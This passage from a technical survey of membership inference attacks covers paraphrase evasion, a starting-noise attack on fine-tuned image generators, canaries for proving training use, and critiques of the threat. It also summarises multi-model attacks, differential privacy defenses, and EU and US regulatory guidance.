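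But the information in a text can survive rewording. Duan and colleagues give the example of "Product launch in Q2, 2025", which reveals the same secret as "Q2 2025 release". A model fine-tuned on the paraphrase may reveal the launch date even if an attack on the original sentence finds nothing. An attacker who knows about SOFT could also paraphrase the candidate text in many ways and test every version, and there is no proof that SOFT resists such an attack.

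Private fine-tuning, which uses DP-SGD only during fine-tuning, does limit it. If just one record contains the launch date, the guarantee limits what an attacker could learn from that record, in any wording. If several employees' emails mention the date, the developer needs a privacy unit larger than one email. The loss of accuracy can be small, as the earlier RoBERTa-Large example shows.

### Image generators

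Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a developer adds noise to real images and teaches the model to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a caption. People often fine-tune these models on small private collections, such as their own photographs or artwork.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Noise as a Probe*, found a flaw that an attacker can use. The noise never completely hides the training image. At the noisiest step of training, Stable Diffusion, a widely used public model, still keeps the original image at about 7% of its strength. A fine-tuned model can learn to connect these traces with its training images. The attack has three steps:

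1. The attacker takes the public model from which the developer started and runs it backwards on the candidate image. This produces starting noise that contains traces of the image.
2. The attacker gives this noise and the image's caption to the target model, which generates a new image.
3. If the new image is very close to the candidate, the attacker calls the candidate a member.

The attacker needs no shadow models and no access to the target model's internals. Lian and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on four collections of 416 to 2,500 images each. The attack's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90, and it identified 14% to 22% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

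They then tested two defenses on one collection, MS-COCO. One detects memorization during training and adjusts the training to reduce it. The other is the usual random cropping and flipping of images. The table compares their attack with SecMI and PIA, earlier attacks that need access to the model's intermediate steps, and Feature-C, which trains shadow models.

| Attack | AUC, no defense | AUC, both defenses | TPR at 1% FPR, no defense | TPR at 1% FPR, both defenses |
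|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecMI | 0.894 | 0.512 | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| PIA | 0.744 | 0.544 | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Feature-C | 0.733 | 0.710 | 14.6% | 13.2% |
| Starting noise | 0.911 | 0.867 | 22.9% | 17.9% |

A developer who tested the defenses only with SecMI would have wrongly concluded that they worked almost perfectly. The original evaluation of MemGuard led to the same mistake with classifiers. Lian and colleagues did not report a comparison with DP-SGD.

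The attack needs a service that lets users set the starting noise, as open-source software does but many commercial generators do not. It is also less accurate when the attacker has to use automatically generated captions, which lowered the AUC on MS-COCO from 0.905 to 0.635 and the TPR from 21.8% to 5.6%.

### Proving that a model used a record

A newspaper that suspects an AI company of training on its articles might offer a high membership score as evidence in court. The court would need to know the attack's FPR, which is how often a model that had not trained on the article would give a score that high. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* argues that an accuser generally cannot measure the FPR, because that would require retraining the company's model without the article.

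The newspaper could instead test articles that the company certainly did not use, but these are usually newer, so the results have the same date problem as the flawed benchmarks. The correction by Even and colleagues does not solve this, because it estimates an average over many texts and the court has to decide about a single text.

In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that attacks often label non-members as members if they closely resemble a real member. They imagine an auditor who uses an attack to show a jury that a company trained on sensitive data. The company's lawyers then show that the attack also flags many similar records the company never used. Rezaei and Liu conclude that an attack can identify a kind of record that the model memorized, but not which record of that kind was in the training data. This seems to conflict with Duan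 and colleagues' finding that reworded members look like non-members, but changing individual tokens tends to make a text less natural and raises its loss, whereas Rezaei and Liu's similar records were other real records.

The 2024 paper allows three exceptions. One is a random canary planted before the company collects the data. Suppose the newspaper makes up 1,000 random sentences, picks one by lot and hides it in an article. After the company releases its model, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000. If the company did not train on the article, the draw had no effect on the model, so the published sentence is equally likely to have any rank. The chance that it is among the k lowest losses is

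FPR = k / 1,000.

The newspaper can calculate this without training any model. If the published sentence has the lowest loss of all, the chance of a false accusation is 0.1%.

Watermarked text, which carries a hidden pattern that its owner chose at random, works the same way. The remaining exception is extraction, in which the accuser gets the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. A model that never trained on the passage is very unlikely to do that by chance.

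Canaries and watermarks work only for texts whose owners added them before the company collected the data, which leaves out most existing books and articles. Extraction works for older texts, but only for those that a model has memorized almost completely. If other websites copied a text, all three methods show at most that the company trained on some copy of it. A court may also be able to order a company to disclose its training data, which would settle the question better than any attack. A membership score might still help to justify such an order.

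### Is the threat overstated?

Some researchers think these attacks threaten privacy much less than the literature suggests. An early example is *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2020), which found that attacks of that time could not combine high accuracy with a low false positive rate, even when the attacker had several advantages. Rezaei and Liu considered such attacks impractical because most records in the world are non-members.

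The most detailed recent version comes from Jebreel and colleagues, who reviewed 13 well-known attacks on classifiers. Besides a condition on the data, described earlier, they require an attack to meet four conditions at once:

- The target model does not overfit, meaning that its accuracy on training records is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on new ones.
- The target's accuracy is within 5% of the best known result for its task.
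- At least 95% of the attack's accusations are correct when 10% of the candidates are members.
- The attack takes a reasonable amount of computation.

No attack met all four conditions on any data set. Of the 37 cases with enough information to judge overfitting, 27 involved overfitted models, and only seven met the first two conditions. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that defenses such as DP often reduce accuracy more than the threat justifies. They note that in medicine even a 1% loss of accuracy can harm patients with rare diseases. They prefer to protect the data directly, for example by training on a sample of the population or replacing unusual values.

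The review by Jebreel and colleagues shows that researchers have often attacked unrealistic models, but it is weaker evidence that attacks on realistic models would fail. In many cases, an attack missed a condition because of the target model the researchers chose. For example, LiRA met the overfitting and precision conditions on CIFAR-10, but its target was 90% accurate, which the review compares with a best result of 99.5%. A network needs pretraining on a huge outside dataset to reach 99.5%. A clinic without such a dataset may have to release a model much like LiRA's target.

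The false-positive objection has also become much weaker since 2020, because Carlini and colleagues built LiRA to find members at a very low false-positive rate. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that an attacker can add to existing attacks to limit the expected share of accusations that are false. The attacker still needs suitable data to set this limit, and a strict limit may allow few accusations.

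Clinics that treat rare diseases often lack the large and varied training sets that Jebreel and colleagues expect developers in sensitive fields to have, and which reduce leakage. Huang and colleagues trained three models on a collection of 10,015 skin images to predict the diagnosis, the patient's age and the lesion's location on the body. They kept all images of the same lesion together, so that no lesion appeared among both members and non-members. The attack had an AUC of 0.738 against the diagnosis model and 0.829 against the location model. Both models would fail the sceptics' accuracy test, since the diagnosis model was 71.8% accurate and the location model only 29.1%. The results show how much a model can leak when data is scarce, but a hospital would not normally use models this inaccurate.

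#### Several models from one data set

Reviews and audits usually consider one model at a time, but an organization with valuable data often trains several. Huang and colleagues showed that an attacker who can query all of them learns more from them together than from any single one. The attacker trains shadow models for every task, collects scores, losses and similar measures from each model, and combines these measures in one attack classifier.

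The gain follows from the likelihood ratio that LiRA estimates. Suppose each of three models gives an answer that is three times as likely if the person is a member. If the models' errors are independent, the ratios multiply to 27. An attacker who started with even odds goes from 75% certainty with one model to 96% with three. In practice, models trained on the same people tend to memorize some of the same records, so the gain is smaller. Huang and colleagues express it as

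gain = (Σ_i w_i)² / (Σ_i Σ_j w_i w_j ρ_ij),

where w_i is the strength of model i's leak and ρ_ij is the correlation between the leaks of models i and j. With three equally leaky models, the gain is 3 if the leaks are unrelated, 1.5 if every correlation is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. Tests on photographs of celebrities agreed with this. Adding a model that detects big noses to one that predicts gender raised the attack's AUC by 0.158, while adding a model that detects hats raised it by only 0.017. The nose model differed most from the gender model in its internal representation of the photographs, and the hat model differed least.

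On UTKFace, a collection of about 23,000 face images, the best attack on one model had an AUC of 0.793, and the combined attack had an AUC of 0.925. At an FPR of 1%, the combined attack raised the TPR from 5.1% to 10.5%. It makes the average person much easier to detect, but if one candidate in 100 were a member, only about 10% of the people it flagged at this FPR would be members.

Huang and colleagues tested several defenses on the same faces. Returning only labels lowered the combined attack's AUC to 0.775, still higher than the 0.694 of the best label-only attack on one model. A single network that performs all three tasks also leaked less than three separate networks, with AUCs of 0.799 and 0.960 in that comparison. But the single network was 13 percentage points less accurate at predicting race and almost seven points less accurate at predicting gender.

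DP-SGD did best. The next table comes from a separate test with smaller networks.

| Training | ε | Accuracy, race | Age error in years | Best attack on one model, AUC | Combined attack, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 76.6% | 7.5 | 0.740 | 0.879 |
| DP-SGD, little noise | 635 | 72.0% | 8.7 | 0.533 | 0.550 |
| DP-SGD, more noise | 22.7 | 67.0% | 10.2 | 0.514 | 0.519 |

The evidence for protection in these tests is again experimental, because an ε of 22.7 provides almost no formal guarantee. A developer who wants a meaningful guarantee has to calculate it for all the models together, as in the earlier example of ten released models. A hospital's guarantee weakens in the same way if it trains a new model on the same patients every year.

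### What regulators ask for

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a trained model, as well as to its training records, if the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in its December 2024 Opinion 28/2024 that developers cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from it or obtain such data through queries, even by accident.

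Under the GDPR, the assessment has to consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. Jebreel and colleagues rely on this wording to dismiss attacks that need many shadow models. But an attacker's means can change. For example, the starting-noise attack on image generators needs no shadow models, and its developers ran every experiment on a single consumer graphics card.

The opinion lists resistance to membership inference among the evidence that authorities may consider, along with resistance to extraction and reconstruction of training data. It sets no numerical limits and leaves authorities to decide case by case. A developer could therefore present an average AUC near 0.5, although this average can hide a few badly exposed people. TPR at low FPR on well-chosen canaries, or a DP guarantee with a small ε for each person, would be much stronger evidence.

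In July 2025, the French authority, CNIL, also called for attack tests in its recommendations on how to decide whether a model falls under the GDPR. According to Jebreel and colleagues, the UK's data protection authority and NIST both regard membership inference as a possible breach of the training data's confidentiality. NIST cannot fine anyone, but many organizations use its terms and standards. Its 2025 taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classifies membership inference as a privacy attack, along with data reconstruction and model theft. It presents DP as a defense for training data but notes that DP does not stop an attacker from copying the model.
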